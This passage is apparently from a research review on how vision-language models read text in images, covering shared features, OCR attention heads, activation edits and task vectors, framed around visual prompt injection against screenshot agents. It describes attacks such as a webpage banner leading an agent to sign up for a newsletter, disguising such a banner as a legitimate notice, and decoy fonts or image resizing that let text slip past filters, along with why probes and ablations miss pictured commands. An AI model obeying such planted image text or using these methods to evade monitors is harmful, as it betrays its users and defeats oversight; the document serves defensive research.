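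These models can still match photographs with captions, so something must connect the two sets of features. Papadimitriou and colleagues measure the connection between image feature $i$ and text feature $j$ with a bridge score:

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The average runs over matching pairs of images and captions, so the first factor is large when the two features tend to fire together. The second factor is the cosine between their directions $d_i$ and $d_j$. For example, an image feature for surfboards has strong bridges to a cluster of text features for the ways captions describe surfing.

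The vectors for two images, or for two captions, are also closer on average than the vectors for an image and a caption. This separation is known as the modality gap. CLIP's training does little to close it because the loss only compares the right caption with the wrong ones, so any extra distance between an image and the captions cancels out if it is the same for every caption.

The SAE itself causes part of the split between image and text features, so the models may share more features than the split suggests. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each feature's direction as a classifier to separate images from captions. Many directions did little better than guessing, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, even though the features fired for only one modality. This happens because the SAE has a cut-off that keeps only the strongest features. Suppose captions about kettles score 0.9 along the kettle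 direction, photographs of kettles score 0.5, and a feature needs 0.6 to be kept. The SAE will then record the feature only for captions, giving it a modality score of 0, although the photographs also point in that direction.

The dictionary also changes from one training run to the next. The researchers trained five SAEs with 4,096 features each on the same SigLIP2 vectors, varying only the random starting point. The average similarity between matched features was 0.16 overall, but 0.92 for the 512 most active features, which account for about 99 percent of all activation. Common features such as "red" or "two women" reappear in every run, while rare ones such as "yaks" may not. A feature for a particular kind of command on a webpage would presumably be rare, so a defender who retrains the SAE might not find it again.

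### Matching pursuit finds more balanced features

If the cut-off hides shared features, a different way of choosing features should reveal more of them. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an SAE around matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. An ordinary SAE scores all features at once against the same activation. Matching pursuit picks one at a time and subtracts what that feature explains before it picks the next. With $r_0$ as the activation at the start (minus a constant), each step is

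$$j_t = \arg\max_j\; d_j \cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_{j_t} \cdot r_t)\, d_{j_t}$$

On CLIP vectors from equal numbers of COCO images and captions, ordinary SAEs again produced features with modality scores near the extremes. The matching-pursuit SAE's scores were spread much more evenly, with many in the middle. AIMv2 and both versions of SigLIP gave similar results. Costa and colleagues suggest that the first steps of matching pursuit remove whatever marks a vector as an image or a caption, leaving a remainder that is more similar across the two.

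This account is plausible, but the score doesn't measure meaning, and that counts against the account here too. Late steps work on small residuals, and one feature might help reconstruct unrelated residuals from images and captions. Showing that the balanced features are cross-modal would require checking that each has the same meaning in images and in text. Costa and colleagues also don't present their SAE as a better tool in general. They built it to fit concepts arranged in a hierarchy, and warn that it may suit other structures poorly.

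### One concept along two directions

An SAE trained on both modalities has only one direction for each feature. If it is to use a single feature for pictured and typed kettles, the two must lie along roughly the same direction. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, tested that assumption. They write the vector $x$ of an image and the vector $y$ of its caption as

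$$x = \sum_i z_i\,\phi_i, \qquad y = \sum_i z_i\,\psi_i$$

Both contain concept $i$ with the same strength $z_i$, but its direction may be $\phi_i$ in images and $\psi_i$ in text.

The researchers trained separate SAEs on images and captions. For 65 of COCO's object categories, they found the image feature and the text feature that best identified each one, and compared the two features' directions. The average cosine distance was 0.511, or a cosine similarity of about 0.49 and an angle of roughly 60 degrees. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would have a cosine similarity close to zero, so the paired directions are clearly related but far from identical.

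Features from two SAEs trained on the same modality lay closer together than image and text features did, so random differences between training runs don't explain the gap. Poor matching could account for some of the gap. An SAE trained on captions may divide concepts differently from one trained on photographs, so the best feature for a category might represent "kitchen" in one and "fork" in the other.

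Lee and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that an SAE with enough capacity gets its lowest error by storing both directions as separate features. Many of the single-modality features in a dictionary could therefore be pairs that represent the same concept. Replacing such a pair with a single direction halfway between them loses a fraction $(1-\rho)/2$ of the concept's squared strength, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two directions. At $\rho = 0.49$, the loss is about a quarter.

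The recommended method keeps the two SAEs separate and then pairs their features according to which ones fire together on matching images and captions. Image and text features do correspond, but finding the correspondence requires these matched examples. When the resulting feature strengths were used to find an image's caption, the correct one came first in 16.0 percent of cases, compared with 6.1 percent for a shared SAE and almost none for separate SAEs without pairing.

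Lee and colleagues calculate that a concept contributes to the similarity between images and captions in proportion to how often and how strongly it occurs, so CLIP's training may align rare concepts less closely than common ones.

### What a probe trained on text reads in an image

These angles matter to a defender who wants to train a detector on typed text, which is easy to collect, and use it on screenshots. Suppose the detector is a linear probe for the concept "an instruction to the assistant". The probe has learned the text direction $\psi$, and in images the concept lies along $\phi$, with a cosine of 0.4 between the two. Both directions have length 1. For a typed instruction of strength 2, the probe reads $2\,\psi\cdot\psi = 2$. For a pictured instruction of the same strength it reads

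$$\psi \cdot (2\phi) = 2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$$

if nothing else in the image points along $\psi$. A defender who raises the alarm at readings above 1 would catch the typed instruction and miss the pictured one.

Lowering the threshold helps, but only so far. Suppose that other content on the page adds random noise to every reading, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.5. The error rates are then:

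| Alarm threshold | Typed instructions missed | Pictured instructions missed | False alarms on harmless content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2% | 66% | 2% |
| 0.4 | under 1% | 21% | 21% |

The modality gap could also shift all image readings up or down. A new threshold for images would easily correct that shift, but it would not easily correct the loss of signal, because the noise stays the same size.

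Ablation has the same problem. If the defender removes the text direction from the image's activation, $2\phi - 0.8\,\psi$ remains. Its component along the image's own direction is $2 - 0.8 \times 0.4 = 1.68$, or 84 percent of the original strength, so the edit would leave the pictured instruction largely intact even though it would erase a typed one entirely.

A defender could still detect pictured instructions with a probe along the direction halfway between $\phi$ and $\psi$, which would give about 1.67 for both kinds of instruction. To find that direction, the defender has to include images in the training data. How large the angle is inside a VLM, where an agent's defender would work, is also unclear. Lee and colleagues measured only CLIP-like models and name VLMs such as LLaVA as future work. In a VLM, the image vectors pass through many layers of the language model, which could bring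 the two directions closer together.

### Shared features inside vision-language models

Liao and colleagues trained SAEs on image patches and text tokens together at four layers of the language model inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For each feature, a VLM described the parts of pictures that most activated that feature. A language model summarised these descriptions and the feature's text examples separately, then judged whether the two summaries meant the same thing.

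The researchers compared an ordinary SAE with a structured one of their own, which adds penalties that push each feature to cover one coherent region of a picture. Multiplying the share of features that respond to both modalities by the share of those with matching meanings gives the following:

| Layer | Ordinary SAE, responds to both | Ordinary SAE, same meaning in both | Structured SAE, responds to both | Structured SAE, same meaning in both |
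|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 23% | 72% | 24% |
| 10 | 77% | 25% | 48% | 18% |
| 15 | 68% | 22% | 40% | 14% |
| 20 | 66% | 20% | 55% | 18% |

Most features of the ordinary SAE respond to both images and text, the opposite of the result in CLIP's joint space. But only about a quarter or a fifth of all features have the same meaning in both. The result also depends on the choice of SAE. At layer 15 of the same model, 68 percent of the ordinary SAE's features respond to both images and text, compared with 40 percent of the structured SAE's.

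The judging step also adds uncertainty. Liao and colleagues counted any consistency score above zero as a match, which is lenient. But one feature was summarized as "Big Ben" for text and as an ornate clock tower for images, and a strict judge could call these different concepts even though they may well refer to the same building.

A stricter standard yields far fewer shared features. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, examined the first 5,000 features of an SAE at layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, another open VLM. They labelled 2,291 as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal, so under 5 percent of the features they could label were multimodal. A feature counted as multimodal only if its image and text descriptions had a similarity of at least 0.8. The result depends heavily on that threshold: of the 249 features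 they compared, 223 (90 percent) passed at 0.7 and 23 (9 percent) at 0.9.

Sharing also depends on depth, though the studies disagree about how. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trained a transcoder for each of the 34 layers in the language model of Gemma 3 4B. They found features that combine visual and semantic concepts only in the higher layers. Visually similar features also clustered and fired together, so the language model seems to keep a distinctly visual space. In Qwen2.5-VL, by contrast, features with matching meanings were about as common at layer 5 as at layer 20. It is hard to say why the results differ, because the two studies used different models and methods, and Yang and colleagues relied on human experts to interpret the features.

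Engineers who need image and text features to correspond train for it explicitly. In *SAVERA*, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) connected an image encoder to a separately trained language model and represented both with one set of sparse features. They warn that this alone "does not guarantee" that a feature has the same meaning in each, so they added a training objective that pushes every feature to respond similarly to a picture and its caption.

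The first claim therefore holds in a weak form. Some features in VLMs respond to the same concept in images and text, but the share ranges from under 5 percent to about 25 percent across these studies, and no single figure describes VLMs in general.

### A pictured dog and the written word "dog"

The dictionary studies leave out the comparison that matters most for visual prompt injection. They mostly compare photographs with typed text. One of Liao and colleagues' features, for example, responds to photographs of dogs and to "puppy" and "dog" in captions. This shows that the model connects a dog with its typed name. It doesn't show what happens when the word "dog" appears in the picture, as it would on a banner. "Dog" can reach a VLM in three forms, which makes three comparisons:

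| Comparison | Studies that test it |
|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog and typed "dog" | Templeton and colleagues, Papadimitriou and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, Liao and colleagues, Lanza and colleagues |
| Photograph of a dog and picture of the word "dog" | Goh and colleagues, in CLIP's image encoder |
| Picture of the word "dog" and typed "dog" | None of these |

Some photographs in the dictionary studies contain lettering, but the researchers didn't separate it from the rest of the picture, so a feature that responds to a shop sign might be responding to the shop rather than the words on the sign.

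Joseph and colleagues and the University of Virginia group found features for lettering in CLIP's image encoder, but such a feature might respond equally to "dog", "log" and a string of random letters. A feature for the written word "dog" would have to respond to "dog" in any font and not to "log". To be cross-modal, it would also have to respond to the typed word.

An image can inject a command without depicting any object, but its words must activate features that the same words would activate if typed. This could happen even in a model with entirely separate features for a photograph of a dog and the typed word "dog", because reading a word and recognising an animal may take different routes through the model.

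## How a vision-language model reads words in an image

Attention heads in a VLM carry words from the image patches that show them to the answer it generates. Several groups have searched for the heads that matter most for reading. If the same heads also copy typed words, then words in images and typed words share at least part of a pathway in the model.

### Finding the heads

Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, adapted a test for language models. In the original, researchers hide a passkey in a long typed text, ask the model for it, and record which heads attend to the passkey while the model writes it out. They call these retrieval heads. Baek and colleagues rendered the long texts as 2 to 12 images, so that the model had to read the passkey from pixels, and gave each head $h$ the score

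$$S_h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the correct answer, and $g_h$ is the set of tokens the model wrote while the head's strongest attention was on a patch showing the answer. If the passkey has four tokens and the head attends to the right patches for three of them, the head scores 0.75. A head counted as a text-reading head if its score averaged more than 0.1 over 1,200 tests and exceeded 0.1 in at least 120 of them.

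The study found on average 91 percent more reading heads than retrieval heads in the two models it covered, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B. Characters with similar shapes activated many of the same heads. For example, "1" and "i" shared four of their five most active heads, and "9", "g" and "q" shared three.

The researchers then switched off 20 heads at a time and asked two kinds of question. DocVQA asks about a picture of a document, while Natural Questions comes with typed passages. The scores are F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one:

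| Heads switched off | Qwen2-VL, pictured document | Qwen2-VL, typed passages | InternVL2, pictured document | InternVL2, typed passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 58.0 | 39.1 | 58.3 |
| 20 reading heads | 59.7 | 56.8 | 24.2 | 56.6 |
| 20 retrieval heads | 67.1 | 36.4 | 38.2 | 58.9 |
| 20 random heads | 75.1 | 57.3 | 38.3 | 57.6 |

Reading heads clearly matter for pictured text and hardly at all for typed text. The role of the retrieval heads is less clear. Switching them off in Qwen2-VL also lowered performance on pictured documents by nine points, which would be odd if they handled only typed text.

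### Reading as a form of copying

Baek and colleagues concluded that reading heads form a distinct group. The heads' overlap with retrieval heads, measured by Jaccard similarity (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one), was 0.347 for Qwen2-VL and 0.133 for InternVL2.

Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They had models transcribe whole passages, tables and formulas instead of picking out one answer, and ranked the heads by a similar score. Separately, they ranked the heads that copy from typed text. In Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B, the two top-20 lists shared 13 to 17 heads (a Jaccard similarity of 0.48 to 0.74).

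Some of the disagreement comes from the measure, Jaccard similarity. If one set has 1.91 times as many heads as the other, their similarity can't exceed $1/1.91 \approx 0.52$, even when the larger set contains all of the smaller one. Compared with that maximum, 0.347 is a fairly large overlap. But the figure for InternVL2 is still low, and Huangfu and colleagues tested only Qwen models for overlap. Transcribing a whole page may also use more of the general copying heads than finding a single passkey does.

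Switching heads off gives better evidence than counting them. When Huangfu and colleagues switched off Qwen2-VL's top 20 copying heads, its error rate in transcribing running text rose from 0.11 to 0.62. When they switched off the top 20 heads for reading running text, its recall of a fact hidden in typed text fell from 0.91 to 0.36. Switching off the shared heads lowered accuracy on questions about which objects are in a picture by at most 0.56 percentage points, so the effect wasn't a general loss of vision. The link was weaker in Qwen3-VL, where switching off 27 heads for reading running text left recall of typed facts at 0.97, though switching off the heads for reading tables and formulas had a large effect.

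Another experiment tested what the shared heads carry. The researchers made pairs of images that differed in one character, such as "Score = 3" and "Score = 8". Let $E$ be the patches that show this character, $\alpha_j$ the attention a head pays to position $j$, and $V_j$ the information it takes from there. For image A, they replaced the head's output with

$$\tilde{o} = \sum_{j \notin E} \alpha_j^{A} V_j^{A} + \sum_{j \in E} \alpha_j^{A} V_j^{B}$$

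(leaving out a fixed output matrix). The head still attends to the same places, but receives the 8 from image B where the 3 used to be. On 184 pairs of text images, this moved the model's scores for the two characters 4.5 units towards the swapped-in one, compared with 0.7 for random heads. Swapping information from an unrelated part of the image moved them by 0.004. The heads therefore carry some of the information about which character they attend to, but not all of it, since the model still wrote the original character every time.

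Specialist training changes this arrangement little. Huangfu and colleagues trained both Qwen models on 12,000 text-recognition examples and compared the heads before and after. For each type of content, between 17 and 20 of the top 20 heads stayed in the top 20, though some became more important and others less. A developer who trains a screenshot agent to read small print better would probably strengthen heads that already read text.

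Those heads may exist before the model is trained on images. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-VL-8B with Qwen3-8B, a language model without vision. Of the vision model's 58 strongest heads for finding facts in typed text, 46 were also among the strongest in the language model. Across six VLMs, largely the same heads found a fact whether it was typed or rendered as an image, with an average overlap of 79 percent. The overlap between the heads for typed facts and those for ordinary pictures was 51 percent.

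The dictionary-learning studies of features did not compare pictured words with typed words. Li and colleagues made this comparison for attention heads, but two inputs can pass through the same head and still be represented along different directions in activation space.

### The same heads also name objects

In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) placed random words on photographs and scored each attention head by how strongly its output favoured the word shown. Switching off the highest-scoring 10 percent of heads stopped all four models from reading the words, while switching off random heads from the same late layers impaired reading less.

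These heads turned out to do more than read. With their attention redirected to a patch showing a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote "feathers". Feucht and colleagues then combined the heads into one matrix,

$$L = \sum_{h} W_O^{h}\, W_V^{h}$$

where $W_V^h$ extracts information from a position and $W_O^h$ writes it into the output. Applying $L$ to a patch's activation shows what the heads would write if they all attended to that patch. A patch with the painted word "PATHWAY" gave the token "pathway", and a patch of sky gave "cloud", in some cases from the very first layer of the language model.

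This is decent evidence that the same transformation maps both the pictured word and the object to the model's vocabulary. But the transformation connects them to the word the model *writes*, which may not have the same features as a word the user *types*. The matrix also worked in reverse. After the researchers used it to remove "tractor" from a photograph's activations and add "revolver", Qwen3-VL-8B described a surreal revolver fitted out like a classic car.

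Switching off these heads as a defense would therefore impair other abilities as well as reading. The damage also depends on which heads are chosen. Steinberg and Gal switched off 13 percent of the heads in Qwen3-VL-4B, selected by how much attention went to text, and did far less damage to reading. Feucht and colleagues selected heads by their output, which seems to identify the ones a model depends on, though the two studies also used different tasks.

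### Projecting reading out of the activations

For their main experiment, Steinberg and Gal edited the activations that all heads read from and write to. They took photographs containing signs, labels and screens from a collection called EgoTextVQA and had an image-editing model paint out the text. They then ran both versions through a VLM and subtracted the activations at each layer $\ell$:

$$\Delta h_\ell = h_\ell^{\text{original}} - h_\ell^{\text{inpainted}}$$

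The two pictures differ only in the text, so the difference should contain what the text contributed. The researchers collected these differences for 315 images and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the differences vary most. Finally, they removed the top $N$ directions $p_i$, each of length 1, from the activations on new images:

$$h_\ell^{\text{edited}} = h_\ell - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} (h_\ell \cdot p_i)\, p_i$$

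They set $\alpha$ to 1, which removes each direction completely. Suppose an activation is $(5, 0)$ and there is a single direction, $(0.6, 0.8)$. The activation's component along that direction is $5 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 3$. Subtracting $3 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4)$ leaves $(3.2, -2.4)$, which has no component along the direction. The edit changes both numbers, including the second, which was zero, so it may affect any other concept that uses either one.

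At layer 17 of Qwen3-VL-4B, a single direction accounted for 72.9 percent of the variance in the differences between activations for images with and without their text. The result hardly depended on how the text was removed, since even simple blurring gave 68.4 percent. Painting out random boxes without text gave 12.3 percent, and removing the resulting directions lowered reading accuracy by only 0.1 points, so the method seems to find something specific to text.

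Removing the top direction at layer 17 lowered accuracy by 32.0 points, and removing the top five lowered it by 53.6, so the 72.9 percent is not the share of reading that the top direction carries. One direction can hardly distinguish thousands of words. It may track whether text is present, or how much there is, while the words themselves are spread over many smaller directions.

### Where reading enters in five models

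Steinberg and Gal repeated the edit layer by layer. The table gives the largest loss of reading accuracy in percentage points, with the layer in brackets. They reused the directions from EgoTextVQA on two other collections, OCRBench, which has varied lettering, and InfoVQA, which has infographics.

| Model | Most sensitive layers | EgoTextVQA | OCRBench | InfoVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B (28 layers) | 8–15 and 25–26 | 62.4 (26) | 20.0 (26) | 72.0 (26) |
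| Qwen3-VL-4B (36 layers) | 16–20 | 69.6 (18) | 30.8 (30) | 22.0 (4) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (36 layers) | 17 | 49.7 (17) | – | – |
| Phi-4-multimodal (32 layers) | 3–9 | 44.3 (8) | 4.0 (1) | 18.0 (10) |
| InternVL3.5-4B (36 layers) | 2–3 | 75.3 (2) | 69.0 (2) | 29.0 (17) |

Steinberg and Gal attribute the pattern to where image vectors enter the model. Phi-4 and InternVL receive all of them at the input, and reading is most sensitive in the early layers. Qwen3-VL also receives image vectors at deeper layers, and they argue that this delays reading until the middle of the network.

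Five models are too few to establish that. All three models with the later entry belong to one family, so anything else peculiar to Qwen3-VL would explain the result equally well. The smallest of the three also has its largest loss at layer 26 of 28, where an edit might interfere more with writing the answer than with reading.

The directions transfer to other collections, but unevenly. Phi-4 lost just 4 points on OCRBench. The figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because each is the worst result over all layers, and the worst layer for Qwen3-VL-4B changed from 18 to 30 to 4 across collections. A defender has to choose the layer before knowing what kind of text an attacker will use.

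### What the models lost along with reading

To measure side effects, Steinberg and Gal used questions that don't require reading, about the number of objects, their positions, and everyday scenes in general. These are the edits they highlight for each model, with accuracy before and after:

| Model | Edit | Counting | Spatial | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Layer 12, 5 directions | 90.3 → 95.9% | 78.0 → 72.0% | 66.0 → 60.0% |
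| Qwen3-VL-4B | Layers 17–19, 5 directions | 91.4 → 95.7% | 81.5 → 79.5% | 75.0 → 76.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Layers 17–19, 5 directions | 90.2 → 93.1% | 82.0 → 79.0% | 72.0 → 58.0% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | Layer 8, 3 directions | 89.2 → 93.5% | 62.2 → 49.0% | 66.0 → 53.5% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Layer 2, 1 direction | 78.9 → 69.2% | 69.2 → 25.0% | 64.0 → 42.0% |

Only Qwen3-VL-4B kept nearly all of its performance on general questions after the edit. The 8B model lost 14 points on them, which weakens the suggestion that larger models separate reading more cleanly from the rest of vision.

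Four models got better at counting, and Steinberg and Gal suspect that reading competes with other visual processing for space in the activations. They may be right, but the gains need checking. The edit for the 4B model was the best of 14 they tried, and the paper gives conflicting figures for some of the others. For an edit at layer 19, one table implies a gain of 4.8 points and another lists 0.2.

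The early edits harmed InternVL most. Removing five directions at layers 19 to 22 lowered its reading accuracy by 73.2 points, almost as much as the early edits did, but counting stayed at 78.4 percent, spatial questions at 65.5 and general questions at 65.0. This later edit separates reading from general vision quite well, although Steinberg and Gal attribute the harm to a design in which the two can't be separated because everything enters at once. They included layers 19 to 22 as a control, but these layers look like the better place to intervene.

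### From reading to security

Steinberg and Gal propose that monitoring or editing these layers could detect or weaken visual prompt injection, but they did not test this. None of their images contained a command that competed with the user's request, so the accuracy drops show only that the models became worse at reading text in images.

The edit also applies to every position in the sequence, so it changes the activations of the user's typed words as well as those of the image patches, both while the model processes its input and while it writes. The more similar the directions for pictured and typed words are, the more of the user's instruction the edit removes along with the banner. Qwen3-VL-4B still answered short typed questions about pictures, so it can't have lost all ability to process typed language. But the researchers tested no text-only tasks, and an agent has to follow long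 instructions and keep track of what it typed in earlier steps.

Dyslexify's main drawback applies here as well, since a screenshot agent has to read text. Steinberg and Gal limit their claims to pictures with a few words and warn that dense documents may behave differently. Most screenshots are closer to dense documents. If the main direction tracks the presence of text, nearly every webpage would also trigger a monitor on that direction.

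Editing only the patches that show the banner may not stop a model from obeying it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar intervention on Qwen3-VL-8B in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*. They planted commands in documents, presented each document either as typed text or as a picture of the page, and stopped all later positions from attending to the command. With typed documents, the model no longer obeyed the commands. With pictures, it still carried out 47 percent of commands to add a line to its answer, compared with 53 percent without the block. Obedience fell to zero only when they blocked attention to the whole page.

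The difference arises because the image encoder mixes information between patches before the language model receives them, so a copy of the command ends up in patches that show something else. When the researchers replaced those other patches with ones from a clean page, the pictured commands stopped working too. The model also transcribed many pictured commands that it didn't carry out, which is another reason not to measure injection by reading accuracy.

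### When people and models read different words

A person and an agent can read different words in the same screenshot, although defences often rely on them reading the same ones. This can happen with Mixfont's *Decoy Font*, a novelty typeface that draws each character as the thin outline of one letter over the blurred shape of another. In its best-known example, the outlines spell "sorry robot" and the shading spells "happy human".

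İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, made 300 such images and showed them to ten people and six models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. The table gives the share of images in which the reader got every word of a layer right, at two image sizes:

| Reader | Outlines, 512 × 512 pixels | Shading, 512 × 512 | Outlines, 64 × 64 | Shading, 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
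| People | 99.7% | 96.3% | 0% | 98.7% |
| Models | 80.3–99.7% | 0–1.0% | 0% | 93.7–100% |

At full size, people read both layers of text in 96 percent of the images. The models read the outlined text but missed the shaded text, even when the prompt explained where it was and how to look for it. With that prompt, the Gemini models usually returned two texts, but the second was mostly invented. Shrinking the image erased the outlines, and the same models then read the shaded text almost perfectly. So they can recognise the blurred letters, and fail only when sharp edges lie on top of them.

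The models were smaller or mid-range, and stronger models may do better. Dezeen's *Decoy Font by Mixfont* (2026) describes screenshots from the font's maker in which the decoy also fooled GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5. But users in a Hacker News thread, *Decoy Font*, posted replies in which GPT-5.6 Sol found both messages, in one case after the user mentioned a hidden one. The weakness extends beyond this typeface. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) found that models with near-perfect scores on clean text did far worse on cut or overlaid characters that people still read easily, in both logographic and alphabetic scripts.

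İncidelen and colleagues tested only transcription, so nobody yet knows whether an agent would follow a command written this way. The effect of image size may be the bigger problem for defenders. If a filter checks a screenshot at full size and the agent receives a much smaller copy, the two could extract different words from the same page.

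## How words in an image come to be followed as instructions

An agent can read the newsletter banner without signing up. Qwen3-VL-8B, for instance, transcribed many commands in images that it never carried out. Some further step must therefore turn the text into a task for the agent. The third claim, that the model treats words in an image as instructions, is about this step.

### What authority image text should have

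OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. Its central part is the chain of command, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply when OpenAI, a developer and a user want different things.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks sources of instructions by authority. OpenAI's own root rules come first, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages and a set of weak defaults. Tool outputs, quoted text and images come near the bottom, with "No Authority". A model may use the information in them, but by default it must not follow commands they contain. The screenshot of the kettle page belongs to this level because it is both an image and a tool output.

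The Model Spec's rule on images dates from the first version of May 2024, which the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the current version, dated 29 October 2026, as a reorganisation around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Two of the changes are relevant to injection. OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as a separate source of risk, and it has moved the rule about controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, where a user can override it.

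Images have no authority by default, but a higher-level instruction can delegate authority to them. If a user photographs the assembly manual for a shelf and asks for help following it, the steps in the manual carry authority. Users can also delegate without saying so. OpenAI gives the example of a coding assistant, which should normally follow the README files in the project it is working on. When tool outputs contain commands, the model should ignore those clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If a command might be intended but could cause serious side effects, the model should ask first. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and tell the user it has done so.

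Under these rules, the agent should ignore the newsletter banner. But it must follow a notice on the same page telling shoppers to choose a delivery country before the shop will show prices, or it will fail at its task. A shop owner who wants the agent to follow the banner would therefore do best to make it look like the notice.

OpenAI's own evaluations of compliance with the Model Spec did not test how often models follow the rule on images, because the prompts covered only text. The later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s out of 100 on those prompts. OpenAI planned to add images and agents later.

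### Typed instructions usually win a direct conflict

*Render Before Reading* (2026) compared typed instructions with instructions written in an image. Six models followed a single instruction almost every time in either form. The researchers then wrote 21 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in French and answering in German. They typed one of each pair, put the other in an image, and varied the order, for 420 queries per model. All six models mostly followed the typed instruction. The paper uses this preference as a defence by turning untrusted text into an image before the model reads it.

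The test differs from an attack in two ways, so its result doesn't establish that a screenshot is a poor place for one. First, neither instruction came from a stranger, so the test measured a preference for typed text rather than a preference for the user. Second, the model could not follow both instructions, whereas the banner adds a task to the user's request. An agent that prefers typed text can still sign up for the newsletter and then compare kettles.

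The preference is also less uniform when models weigh facts instead of instructions. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which VLMs relied too heavily on text that contradicted an image. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, found that the preference depends on the model. In one example, they paired a photograph of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat" and asked what either the image or the caption showed. Many models reported the same modality whichever one they were asked about, but some favoured the image and others the caption. The researchers could see the preference in the models' internal representations, and certain attention heads could shift it. Similar heads may weigh typed instructions against those in an image, but judging which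 description to report is a different problem from deciding whose instructions to follow.

### How a task vector moves from text to images

An instruction in an image can compete with a typed one only if the model represents both as tasks to carry out. Studies of language models found that after a prompt with a few worked examples, the activation at one position near the end summarises the task. Researchers call this activation a task vector. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025) tested whether a vision-language model uses the same task vector when it learns a task from text as when it learns that task from images.

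Suppose the task is to name a country's capital. The researchers gave the model five typed examples, such as "Greece" followed by "Athens", and then one more country without its answer. They saved the activation at the punctuation mark just before the missing answer, at a chosen layer $\ell$. Next they started a new run containing only an image, say the Italian flag, with no examples and no question. At the same layer and the matching position, they replaced the model's activation with the saved one, a step known as patching. In symbols,

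$$h = f_\ell(p_{\text{text}}), \qquad y = f\big(x_{\text{image}} \;\big|\; h_\ell \leftarrow h\big)$$

where $p_{\text{text}}$ is the prompt with the examples, $h$ is the task vector, $x_{\text{image}}$ is the new image and $y$ is the answer. If the model writes "Rome", the vector must have told it to name a capital, since nothing else in the second run did.

Luo and colleagues used six such tasks. The model had to name a country's capital or currency, an animal's Latin name or the word for its young, or a food's colour or flavour. For each task they used 30 items to choose the best layer and 100 others for the test. The three models were LLaVA-1.5, Idefics2 and Mantis-Fuyu, which has no separate image encoder. An answer counted as correct if its first token was right. The table gives average accuracy over the six tasks:

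| Query | Examples | Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Typed | In the prompt | 18% | 9% | 18% |
| Image | Typed | Patched | 32% | 31% | 51% |
| Image | Images | In the prompt | – | 18% | 43% |
| Image | Images | Patched | – | 20% | 31% |
| Text | Typed | Patched | 59% | 34% | 65% |
| Text | Images | Patched | – | 25% | 42% |

With no examples and no patch, the models scored 0 or 1 percent on images. Always giving the most common answer from the examples would have scored 14 percent. (LLaVA-1.5 can't learn from several example images, hence the gaps.)

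A task vector made from typed examples therefore works on an image the model has never seen alongside those examples. Transfer from images to text matters more for injection, because the task then comes from the images. It also works, but less well and very unevenly. In Idefics2, a vector made from pictures of flags gave the right capital for 81 percent of typed country names, while one made from pictures of animals gave the right word for the animal's young for only 4 percent of typed animal names. Luo and colleagues suspect that having to recognise what each picture shows makes the vector noisier.

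The table shows that patching, oddly, beat the ordinary prompt. When the researchers put typed examples before an image, the models tended to describe the image or repeat the input instead of doing the task. The model had already formed a task vector from the examples when it reached the image, so a VLM can evidently represent a task without carrying it out.

Much of this mechanism seems to exist before the model is trained on images. Luo and colleagues compared two of the VLMs with the language models they were built from. Given the same typed examples, each pair produced very similar task vectors, with cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.89, compared with 0.58 for vectors of different tasks. Vectors from the language models also worked on images in the VLMs, slightly better than the VLMs' own vectors did (37 versus 32 percent for LLaVA-1.5, and 52 versus 51 percent for Idefics2).

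The researchers translated Idefics2's activation at the punctuation mark into its nearest words at every layer. In roughly the first half of the network, they got little more than the punctuation itself. In the next 40 percent of layers, they got summaries of the task, such as "headquarters" for capitals and "currency" for currencies, and in the last tenth they got the answer. The sequence was the same for typed and pictured examples. In the middle layers, task vectors from images and text clustered together by task, while the activations of the example images and the example words stayed in separate groups.

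The dictionary studies found few features shared between images and text, but a command in an image may not need to match a typed one word for word inside the model. It would be enough for the model to represent both as the same task at the position where it is about to answer.

### Replacing the task in the prompt

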